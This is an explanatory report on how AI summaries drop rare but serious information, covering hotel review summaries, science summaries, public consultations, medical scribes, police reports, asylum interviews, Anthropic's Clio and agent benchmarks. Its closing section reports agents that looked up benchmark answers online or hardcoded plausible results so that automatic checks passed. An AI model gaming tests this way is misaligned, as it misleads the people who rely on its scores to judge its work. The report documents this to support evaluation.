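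Google summarised the same hotels better. Its overview of the Riu Palace included a warning of "potential for illness", and a search that included the island's name, Sal, also brought up outbreaks of illness and birds around the buffet. For the Britannia International in London, Google mentioned "filthy" conditions, while Tripadvisor said guests often praised the clean rooms. Google also noted that people frequently rate Britannia among the worst hotel chains in the UK. That information probably came from news coverage or surveys, so Google may have had better sources as well as a better way of summarising them.

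Which? chose these hotels as examples, so its investigation gives no error rate. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared Tripadvisor's summaries of 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 reviews. It used a program that scores the tone of a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was larger for hotels with few reviews and for low-rated hotels, where it reached about 0.45.

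Any summary of the majority view is likely to differ somewhat in tone from the average review. If 85% of a hotel's reviews score 0.9 for tone and the rest score −0.4, the average is about 0.7, but an accurate summary of what most guests thought would score 0.9. A tone score also doesn't show whether a summary left out a danger.

Some evidence suggests that the summaries help travellers. Gao, Zhang and Li compared ratings for a set of hotels on Tripadvisor and Expedia. They found that the summaries led to higher and less varied ratings, which they interpret as a sign that guests found hotels that suited them better. This is compatible with what Which? found, because rare harms barely change average ratings. If 2% of guests fell ill and gave one star instead of five, the average would fall by only 0.08 stars.

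### Frequency and severity

Varuni G. and Raja H. (2024), in *Revolutionizing Travel Reviews*, describe how Tripadvisor's machine-learning team built the summaries:

1. A language model searches recent reviews for sentences about set topics, such as cleanliness, location and value.
2. A second model, which the team trained on hand-labelled examples, keeps only the most relevant sentences.
3. GPT-4 writes a short summary of each topic from those sentences. Each topic also gets a one-word opinion, such as "Immaculate", to represent the majority view.
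4. The topic summaries are the source for the overview of the whole hotel.

A report of illness could be lost at any of these steps. The system might not classify a sentence about a child in hospital as being about cleanliness, and a one-word majority opinion can't include exceptions. If the topic summaries don't mention illness, the overview won't either.

Tripadvisor told Which? that it updates the summaries monthly using the previous 12 months of reviews, treats reviews equally whatever their star rating, and highlights what guests mention most. It acknowledged that "serious but relatively rare" problems may not show up as a dominant theme.

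Suppose a hotel has 1,000 reviews, 20 of which report serious illness, and its summary has room for four themes. The table gives each theme an invented value, the amount a typical guest would pay to get the benefit or avoid the problem.

| Theme | Reviews | Value to a guest | Reviews × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good location | 420 | £20 | 8,400 |
| Friendly staff | 380 | £10 | 3,800 |
| Clean rooms | 300 | £15 | 4,500 |
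| Pleasant pool | 250 | £10 | 2,500 |
| Slow check-in | 90 | £5 | 450 |
| Noise at night | 50 | £20 | 1,000 |
| Serious illness | 20 | £2,000 | 40,000 |

When topics are ranked by frequency, illness comes last and the summary is entirely positive. Multiplying each topic's frequency by its value moves illness to first place and the pool out of the top four. Illness would stay in the top four at any value above £125, so its exact value hardly matters.

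Requiring some criticism wouldn't necessarily fix this. The tour-booking site GetYourGuide told PhocusWire, a travel-industry news site, that its summaries always include the most common constructive feedback, which for the invented hotel would be slow check-in. Making the summary proportional wouldn't help much either. *REFER* (2025) describes a system that revises a summary until it matches how often each opinion occurs in the source. That is a reasonable standard for opinions, but it would give the illness reports about two words in a 100-word summary.

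The main problem with ranking by severity is that a few false reports could ruin a hotel. A rival could put "serious illness" at the top of the hotel's page by posting a handful of fake reviews. Tripadvisor doesn't require proof that a reviewer stayed at the hotel, and PhocusWire reports that the site rejected or removed more than 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024.

Ranking by frequency can also be manipulated, though it takes more fake reviews. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* found that Amazon products that were more likely to have fake reviews also had more positive AI summaries. It might be safer to print a count, such as "20 of 1,000 reviews report serious illness", with a link to those reviews so that readers could judge the reports themselves.

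### Tripadvisor's reply

Tripadvisor says it fundamentally disagrees with the premise of Which?'s investigation, *Tripadvisor AI tool gives glowing reviews to dangerous hotels*, which includes the company's full reply. The company describes the summaries as snapshots and says it never intended them to replace individual reviews. Readers can click on any part of a summary to see the quotes behind it, or read all the reviews. Tripadvisor says its AI tools have not hidden or suppressed any reviews. Its software withholds the summary if reviews warn of serious incidents such as death, drugging or sexual assault. The company believes its users have the common sense to check AI advice against the reviews, and it calls the suggestion of danger unfounded.

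Much of this is a good defence. Tripadvisor kept and published the raw data, so Which? could find the problem without access to the company's software. In the home-monitoring study, by contrast, the researchers needed the patients' sensor readings to measure recall against known events.

The rule for withholding summaries also shows that Tripadvisor already gives some events priority because they are severe. The disagreement is about which events should qualify. The reports of illness at the Riu Palace and harassment at the Kaia Coracesium evidently didn't trigger the rule.

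A missing summary is also an unclear warning, because it can just mean that a hotel has too few recent reviews. Tripadvisor has warned travellers more clearly before. According to *TripAdvisor Is Again Accused of Failing Hotel Sexual Assault Victims* (Meyer, 2019), the site apologised in 2017 after rape victims found that it had removed their warnings, then added temporary badges to hotels with reported health, safety or discrimination problems.

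### Whether people read the reviews

Tripadvisor's defence depends on people reading more than the summary. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which AI summaries increased purchases. The summaries also led users to spend less effort on detailed reviews and look at more hotels instead.

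People who do read the reviews seem to take them seriously. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary and four customer reviews. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale before and after seeing each source. The summary moved their ratings by about 0.9 points if they saw it first, but only about 0.4 points if they had already read the reviews. When the summary and reviews disagreed, the reviews moved ratings about twice as far.

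The experiment made the reviews easy to use, because all four were either positive or negative. On a real hotel page, readers first have to find the warnings. A person who reads ten random reviews of the invented hotel has an 82% chance of seeing none of the 20 illness reports. Rory Boland, the editor of Which? Travel, recommends skipping the summary and looking particularly at the one-star reviews, a simple way to sort by severity.

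### How models soften and generalise

Even when a model includes a complaint, it may weaken it. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) classified the tone of 1,000 Amazon reviews and of AI summaries of them. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 7.9% of the summaries were more positive than the review and 8.1% were more negative. The most common change was from positive to neutral. This model therefore tended to weaken both positive and negative opinions rather than make everything sound better, but weakening a safety warning is still harmful.

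Models can also turn a limited finding into a general claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes:

- dropping a quantity or a reference to particular participants, so that a result seems to apply to a whole group;
- changing the past tense to the present;
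- turning a finding into a recommendation.

For example, one trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the weekly dosing and the 26-week period. A hotel summary that says "The rooms are spotless" generalises in a similar way, because it presents some guests' opinions as a fact about the hotel.

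The table shows how often four of the models introduced a broader claim when summarising 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. In the models they tested at different randomness settings, setting randomness to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

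They also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Summaries by university press offices might have been a less demanding comparison. The measure is also strict, since changing "lowered" to "lowers" counts as a generalisation even when the broader claim is true.

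The newest models in that study date from early 2025. In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated unquantified claims more highly than both scientists and laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for reporting science, while the people surveyed clearly disliked them. This suggests the tendency had not disappeared, but the follow-up tested the model's preferences, not its summaries. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

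### Minority views in public consultations

Governments also use language models to summarise what the public tells them. A rare comment may matter here because it contains an argument nobody else made, or because its author has a right to be heard.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on summarizing people's opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from most people's. A small model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

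Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was about 0.02 on AI and up to 0.08 on tariffs, which is more than the 0.07 difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as the idea that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of at most 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. The two minorities overlapped by less than 10%, so asking people whether they hold a minority view would miss most of the unusual arguments.

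The scoring model's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), so the exact gaps are uncertain. Some gap is also inevitable because a short summary can't cover every unusual opinion in as much detail as a common one.

The choice of model can affect which arguments officials see. *When Models Disagree* (2026) tested models on 1,260 public comments about a US proposal on what food shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Models that were about equally good at identifying whether a comment supported the proposal still produced materially different lists of themes. An agency that tested models only on identifying support could choose one without knowing which arguments it would leave out.

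Better instructions may help a model report disagreements that are in its input. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a tool that uses Gemini 3 Flash to summarise comments from local meetings. The tool instructs the model to support every claim with a citation and, where comments conflict, to describe the disagreement and cite both sides. But it gives the model only ten comments per query, so an objection outside those ten can't appear in the summary.

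## AI-written records of medical visits, police incidents and asylum interviews

AI tools write up conversations that only a few people heard, and the write-up can become the official record. Doctors use them for notes of medical visits, police officers use them for incident reports, and the UK Home Office has one for asylum interviews. The raw data is a recording or a transcript. Tripadvisor's reviews stay online, so anyone can compare them with the AI summary, but whether anyone can later find an error in a medical, police or asylum record depends on who keeps the recording or transcript, who may see it and who compares it with the finished record.

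### Twenty medical scribes in Ontario

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note. Ontario's Ministry of Health started and partly funded a programme to expand the use of these tools. The province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors, though clinics may still buy from others.

In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how Supply Ontario had chosen vendors of AI software that writes notes on medical visits. The agency had given every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits. The vendors ran the recordings through their software, and medical professionals from two provincial health bodies checked the resulting notes for accuracy and completeness. The auditors relied on these evaluators' comments rather than running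 their own test, and found that all 20 successful vendors had made at least one type of error.

| Error in the notes | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key mental health details in at least one visit | 17 |
| Missed mental health issues or key details of them in both visits | 6 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information | 9 |

If six vendors missed these details in both visits and another 11 missed them in one, then 23 of the 40 notes lacked important details about the patient's mental health. Omission was therefore the most common type of error. The audit's chart makes it look like the rarest because it shows only the six vendors that missed details in both visits.

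The invented information included blood tests and therapy referrals that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. One note included the phrase "no masses found", although no one had discussed masses. Like the false sentence about normal blood pressure in the home-monitoring study, this could give the next doctor a reason not to check for a problem.

Two recordings are too few to give an error rate for ordinary visits. All the vendors used the same recordings, so one hard-to-hear drug name could account for many of the 12 wrong drugs. The test was also lenient in that vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result. Supply Ontario has agreed to consider live demonstrations in future.

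### How much accuracy counted

Press reports said that accuracy made up only 4% of the procurement score. The audit's figures confirm this, since accurate notes were worth at most 20 of 530 points, or 3.8%.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
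| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points to win approval, with no minimum for any single criterion at this stage. With no points for accuracy, the average approved vendor would still have scored 393 and passed. A vendor that asked for changes to the standard contract could lose up to 53 points, more than twice what it could lose for bad notes. The total score can itself hide a failure, since a clinic that knows only that a product is approved can't tell whether it scored 20 for accuracy or zero.

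Accuracy got slightly more attention than the 4% figure suggests. At an earlier stage, vendors had to declare that their systems produced comprehensive notes, and the points for clinical format partly depended on whether a vendor monitored and improved its accuracy. But a declaration is much weaker evidence than a note that a doctor has checked. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy, security, privacy and bias more weight, saying that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, but in its reply it mentioned them only for security and privacy.

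### The replies to the audit

Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected that the tests were old. "The Auditor General's report headline that 2024-era scribes hallucinated is not news," he said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He added that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes, and that 28% of Canadian physicians now use scribes. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, said in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* that the errors had occurred while the province was assessing the products, not while doctors were using them in practice.

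Both are right that the audit doesn't measure the accuracy of the notes in patients' files today. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and the current versions of these 20 products might do much better on the same recordings. But the criticism of the procurement doesn't depend on how the products perform now, because Supply Ontario's evaluators had found errors in the notes of every vendor it approved, and its scoring allowed vendors to pass anyway.

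Doctors who review AI-written notes are likely to catch some errors more easily than others. A doctor who prescribed one drug will probably notice if the note names another, but could more easily overlook a missing remark about a patient's low mood. OntarioMD, one of the two bodies that supplied evaluators, gave doctors guidelines for reviewing notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had reviewed each one. The auditor recommended requiring this confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether it was feasible. Confirmation would establish who was responsible for a note, but a doctor could still give it without reading the note carefully.

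British Columbia's privacy commissioner warns in *PIPA and AI scribes* that clinicians' reviews may get worse as they become comfortable with a tool that is usually right. The commissioner also notes that background noise, accents and medical conditions that affect speech, all common in clinics, raise error rates. Shelley Spence, Ontario's auditor general, saw her own doctor about a change in her voice and found that the practice was using an AI scribe. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology, she knew such tools could make mistakes, so she asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards.

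### Why clinics delete the recording

A doctor can follow Spence's advice only while the transcript exists, and official guidance generally favours deleting it soon after the visit. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises that a clinic could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate. The guidance came out in March 2026, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). It includes a script for telling patients about the deletion, and allows a clinic to keep the material longer if the clinic needs it to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

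Canadian regulators take a similar position. Ontario's privacy commissioner issued guidance on AI scribes on 28 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario released guidance on AI scribes*). The law firm BLG compared it with the guidance from British Columbia and Alberta in *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines* (2026). The Ontario Medical Association's *AI scribe guidance tips* adds a fixed time limit.

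| Source of advice | What to delete | When |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England | Recording and transcript | After a professional signs off the summary, unless needed to monitor the tool |
| Ontario privacy commissioner | Recording and transcript | Once the clinic has stored a summary that a person has validated |
| British Columbia privacy commissioner | Voice recording | After transcription, unless the clinic has a clear and reasonable purpose for keeping it |
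| Alberta privacy commissioner | Recording and transcript | After transcription and a clinician's validation |
| Ontario Medical Association | Recording and transcript | As soon as the service no longer needs them, and within 30 days |

BLG concludes that the usual way to comply in these provinces is now to keep only the reviewed note in the patient's electronic record. Practice may vary, but a clinic that follows this advice will normally have no recording left when a dispute arises.

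There are strong privacy reasons to delete the recordings. An AI scribe records far more than a doctor would write down, including stray remarks about the family and the voices of any relatives in the room. According to the British Columbia guidance, accent, pitch and speech patterns can identify a person and reveal age, ethnicity or emotional state. Removing the name from a recording therefore doesn't make it anonymous. In 2024, a former staff member's unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients at an Ontario hospital meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

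Recordings kept by a vendor could leak, so deleting them reduces the risk. Eleven of Ontario's 20 approved vendors had supplied none of the outside security reports or certificates that the procurement called for. The evaluators also accepted the vendors' word that they stored the data in Canada.

Deletion also makes errors permanent, because nobody can recompute the note without the recording, just as BLS could not recompute its October rents. If a patient later says she mentioned chest pain and the note doesn't include it, the only other evidence is her memory and the doctor's. Patients in England have a right to a copy of the recording while it exists, and the clinic must pause deletion once they ask. But a patient has little reason to ask before seeing a mistake in the note, and by then the clinic may have deleted the recording.

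The British Columbia regulators' guidance also recommends that clinics regularly audit their scribes for accuracy, which is hard to do without anything to compare the notes with. The province's privacy law requires organisations to destroy personal information they no longer need, but also to keep for at least a year any information they used to make a decision about someone, so that the person has a chance to see it.

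A clinic could use NHS England's exception to keep the recordings of a small random sample of visits, with the patients' agreement, and delete them after an independent check. A purchasing agency could also test the software on simulated visits like Ontario's. These contain no patient's private information, so the agency can keep them indefinitely and run them again whenever a vendor changes its software. The tests would show whether the drafts were improving, but not how carefully a tired doctor reads them at the end of a clinic session.

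### From medical notes to diagnosis counts

An omission in a note can also affect statistics. Coding turns a written note into standard labels for diagnoses and treatments, which health services can then count. NHS England's overview for executives and board members, *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, lists automated coding among the benefits of AI scribes.

In a hypothetical practice, 100 patients discuss depression with their doctor each year. The practice then adopts a scribe that omits it from 15 of their notes. If software assigns codes from the notes, the recorded number falls from 100 to 85, and depression appears to have become less common. Invented symptoms, such as the anxiety that some Ontario notes reported without any basis in the recordings, would raise counts instead. Nobody could tell from the codes whether the patients or the software had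 changed, and the practice would have deleted the recordings that could show which. The Ontario tests suggest that mental health is a sensible place to look for such an effect.

### How Draft One writes a police report

Police departments normally hold on to more of the evidence. Draft One is a tool from Axon, a US company that also makes body cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, investigated it in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. The tool works in these steps:

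1. A version of ChatGPT receives the words spoken on an officer's body-camera recording. It doesn't use the video.
2. It writes a narrative, with placeholders in brackets where the officer should add observations.
3. The officer fills in or deletes the placeholders and corrects any mistakes.
4. The officer signs a statement that the report used Draft One and that they have reviewed and edited it.
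5. The officer copies the text into the department's records system. When the officer closes the window, the draft disappears.

The first step loses a lot because much of what matters in an arrest is silent. If a man reaches into his jacket and nobody mentions it, the model has no record of it. The model can also misinterpret what people say. EFF asks whether a suspect who says "yeah" to show that he is listening might seem to be agreeing or confessing. Officers are supposed to correct such errors, but Axon told one Colorado department about a bug that had, at least three times, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

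*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a serious error in an Australian test of Draft One. The tool wrote that a person with a hidden gun had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage the woman had said there were no threats. An officer caught the mistake because the police were trying the tool on a past case and checked the recording.

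### Why the missing draft matters

Axon chose not to save the drafts. Its product manager told police customers that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches", meaning extra documents police might have to hand over in a court case. Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes a company statement that Draft One mirrors the existing process, in which departments have long saved only the final, approved report. EFF replies that an officer using a word processor is revising their own words, whereas a Draft One report has two authors.

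EFF has the better argument here. The footage can show that a report is wrong, but an auditor also needs the draft to work out how the error got there:

| AI's draft | Final report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The AI made an error and the officer missed it |
| Right | Wrong | The officer introduced an error |
| Wrong | Right | The officer corrected the AI |

Without the draft, the first two cases look the same and the third leaves no trace, so no one can measure how well officers review the drafts. Suppose an auditor compares a sample of final reports with the footage and finds 15 errors. The drafts may have contained 50 errors, of which the officers corrected 35, or 70%. But the final reports would be identical if the drafts had contained only those 15 errors and the officers had corrected none.

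Many departments could not find out which reports involved AI. EFF found no feature for listing them all, only activity logs for a single report or a single officer. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to make such a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required officers to include a disclosure in their reports, so staff could search for the words "draft one", and they found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon was tracking which reports used the tool, and it exported the data for the Colorado department after a journalist asked for the reports.

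Officers may also review AI-written reports less carefully over time. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told a conference that an officer may check every detail of the first few reports but, after dozens that seem accurate, stop reading closely enough to notice an invented fact. "The software does not testify," he said in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* "Your officer is the one who testifies." He cited a court case about immigration enforcement in Chicago, which revealed that at least one federal agent had used ChatGPT to help prepare a use-of-force report. The judge, Sara Ellis, questioned the agents' credibility and was able to identify differences between official accounts and the video because the video still existed.

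### What California requires police to keep

California's governor signed a law on AI-written police reports, Senate Bill 524, in October 2025. It added section 13663 to the California Penal Code, which requires each police agency to have a policy on AI-written reports and sets these rules:

- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
- An officer or other member of the agency must sign the report to verify that they reviewed it and that the facts are true.
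- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio behind the report.

The section defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Under the section, a draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement, which should make departments less nervous about keeping one. A vendor may not sell or share the material but may use it to fix faults and improve accuracy.

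The law fills the main gap EFF found but leaves others. It requires the agency to keep only the first draft, so an officer who disliked that draft could generate another and edit that one. An auditor comparing the first draft with the final report would then attribute the AI's changes to the officer. The law also requires the audit trail to identify the footage, but doesn't require the agency to keep it. Other rules may require that, but the audit trail's reference to the footage is of little use if the footage has been deleted.

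The rules for medical notes and police reports now differ in what they preserve:

| | Medical visit, under the usual guidance | Draft One, as EFF described it in 2025 | California since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Deleted after review | Separate from the draft, under the department's own rules | Identified in the audit trail |
| AI's first draft | No general duty to keep it | Lost when the officer closes the window | Kept as long as the report |
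| Final version | Kept | Kept | Kept, with a disclosure and signature |
| Who checks it | Clinician | Officer | Officer |

In both medicine and policing, the main check on an AI-written record comes from the clinician or officer whose work the tool is meant to speed up. Anyone else needs the recording to repeat that check. A defence lawyer who has the footage can challenge a sentence in a police report, but a patient usually can't do this with a medical note.

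### The first year of the California law

The version of Draft One that EFF had described could not comply with the law. After the law passed, EFF wrote that Axon would have to change the product, officers would have to save the drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using Draft One. Police in Fresno, one of the first departments in the state to adopt the tool, told KVPR that they already had the disclosure, the signature and the audit trail (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, 2025). They were still working with Axon on how to preserve drafts.

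Nobody appears to have published an audit of departments' compliance during 2026, though EFF said it would monitor this. Written policies are easier to find. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) set out the new rules in December 2025, since the law requires a policy whether or not a department uses AI. Such an order shows that a department knows its duties, but someone would have to request a sample of reports and check each for a draft and an audit trail to learn whether the department keeps the drafts.

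More departments will soon have to follow the rules. San Diego's policy had prohibited officers from using AI for reports, but on July 31, 2026, the department asked vendors for information about tools that could help write them, which it described as an exploratory step. Los Angeles has signed a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a tool for drafting summaries from body-camera audio, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026). When a member of the city's police commission raised the risk of bias, the department's chief information officer replied that its AI systems can't make decisions or carry out tasks on their own, and that officers must review each report. The first part of that answer doesn't address the concern, because a tool that makes no decisions can still write a false sentence that a prosecutor relies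 on.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's tool condenses the transcript of an asylum interview for the caseworker deciding the claim, who may not have heard the interview. In its evaluation of a pilot, published in 2025, the department estimated that the tool saved 23 minutes per case. It also reported that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview, and that it had removed these from the pilot. In a sampling check, 45 of 203 summaries (22%) failed.

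Such rates are hard to interpret without knowing how serious the failures were. A missing reference might delay a caseworker by a few minutes, while a missing account of torture could lead to a wrong refusal, but each counts as one failed summary. The 9% and 22% rates are comparable only if both used the same definition of failure.

References to the transcript are useful because they let a caseworker check a sentence in the summary against the applicant's actual answer, but they can't lead to an answer that the summary left out. A doctor may remember what a patient said, but a caseworker who did not conduct the interview would have to read the transcript to find the gap, using up some of the 23 minutes. The applicant is most likely to notice an omission. As long as the transcript stays on file, the applicant's lawyer can point to the missing passage, but only if the lawyer has seen the summary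 or at least knows that the caseworker used one.

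## Summaries of what AI systems do: usage reports, test scores and research write-ups

AI tools also summarise the records of AI systems. A chatbot's developer has millions of conversations to learn from, and one test of an AI agent can take thousands of steps. People mostly see reports on how customers use a system, its test scores, and papers that AI agents write about their own experiments. These papers raise an early form of the concern about AI systems that report on their own work.

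### How Clio turns conversations into themes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations, such as one million from eight days in October 2024.
2. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, describes each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other private details.
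3. Another model turns each description into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A standard method called k-means then sorts the descriptions into k clusters with similar numbers.
4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random descriptions from each remaining cluster, and 50 from just outside it for contrast. It writes a two-sentence summary of the cluster and a name of at most ten words.
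6. A model reads the cluster summaries and removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.
7. Claude groups the clusters under broader and broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen themes.

In the October sample, the largest theme was web and mobile app development, with over 10% of conversations.

There are good reasons to automate this work. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can process 100,000 conversations of average length for $48.81. A person spending three minutes on each would need 5,000 hours. The pipeline also protects users' privacy. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the short descriptions and none of the cluster summaries.

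### Where rare conversations drop out

The minimum cluster size removes rare topics by design, because a cluster of five chats about one small company could identify the people in it. Anthropic doesn't publish its minimums. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak through Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum.

Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50, and 40 people in a sample of a million ask for help stalking a former partner. If k-means puts these conversations in a cluster of their own, Clio discards the cluster. If it puts them in a cluster of 1,000 conversations that are mostly about relationships, they still count toward its total, but the cluster's name probably won't mention them. They make up 4% of that cluster, so the 50 descriptions Claude reads will include about two of them on average, with roughly a one-in-eight chance of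 including none. Under Clio's instructions, Claude should be specific about harmful topics but choose a name that reflects most of the descriptions, not just one or two.

A request can also disappear in the second step, when Claude shortens a long conversation to two sentences. Tamkin and colleagues found that such omissions were the main fault in the descriptions. But when a conversation contained a harmful request, Claude usually kept that one and dropped the others. In this respect Clio does better than Tripadvisor's hotel summaries, which favour whatever guests mention most.

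When Anthropic's safety staff look for abuse, they use a different version of Clio, without the minimum cluster sizes or the privacy check in step 6, and authorised employees can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Small groups could still escape detection. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could reveal how much coordinated abuse someone could carry out before it formed its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

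Clio can also find things that a person reading one chat at a time would miss. It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic banned. Clio also showed that the company's automatic safety filters had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

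### How accurate Clio's themes are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on ordinary conversations and on harmful or suspicious ones:

| Test | Ordinary material | Harmful or suspicious material |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of conversations that reviewers judged accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster names that reviewers judged accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Invented chats that Clio placed under the right topic | 94% | 84% |

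People reviewed 200 descriptions and 183 clusters for the first two rows. For the last row, Claude wrote nearly 20,000 chats on 20 ordinary topics and a similar number on 18 harmful ones. Clio sorted the chats into clusters, then assigned each cluster to one of the known topics. Random guessing would have been right about 5% of the time on the ordinary topics.

These results are good for common topics, but they don't measure how often Clio loses rare ones. The invented topics averaged about 1,000 conversations each, or one in 20 of the whole set, whereas the 40 people in the stalking example are one in 25,000. Testing rare topics would require planting small groups of conversations in a large sample and counting how many of the groups appeared among the final themes.

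### Usage reports in 2026

Clio dates from 2024, though *CLIOPATRA* still described it in March 2026 as Anthropic's tool for analysing chats. OpenAI has begun to publish figures on how its own researchers use AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company sorted this activity into six research phases, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Agents did more of every kind of research activity than at the start of the year, but they rarely did high-level planning.

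In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this breakdown, because readers who saw only the overall figure would think agents were moderately reliable at everything. But these are the company's own estimates, and an outsider would need a sample of the sessions to check what OpenAI counted as success.

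Outsiders can't recompute the figures from Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use Claude, because only a few authorised employees can open the conversations behind a theme. Other researchers can test the method, since Anthropic publishes most of the prompts and has run Clio on a public set of chats. The published results leave out business customers, and Clio can't analyse use by organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

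Requirements to keep raw data can also leave gaps in published test scores. In 2026 Anthropic attached a data-retention requirement to its Claude Fable 5 model. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to test the model under those terms because the test's secret questions would have been retained.

### What a test score leaves out

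Researchers usually measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. The score is the share of tasks the agent passes. It omits the agent's reasoning, the tools it used and the errors it encountered, all of which the log records.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced logs with 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One person reading at an ordinary speed would need more than 60 working years to finish them, so the researchers used Docent, a tool in which language models search logs for behaviour that matches a written description. They applied it to four of the benchmarks, and their most detailed results cover 1,634 logs from three of those four.

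Some of the passes were not real successes. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the automatic checks.

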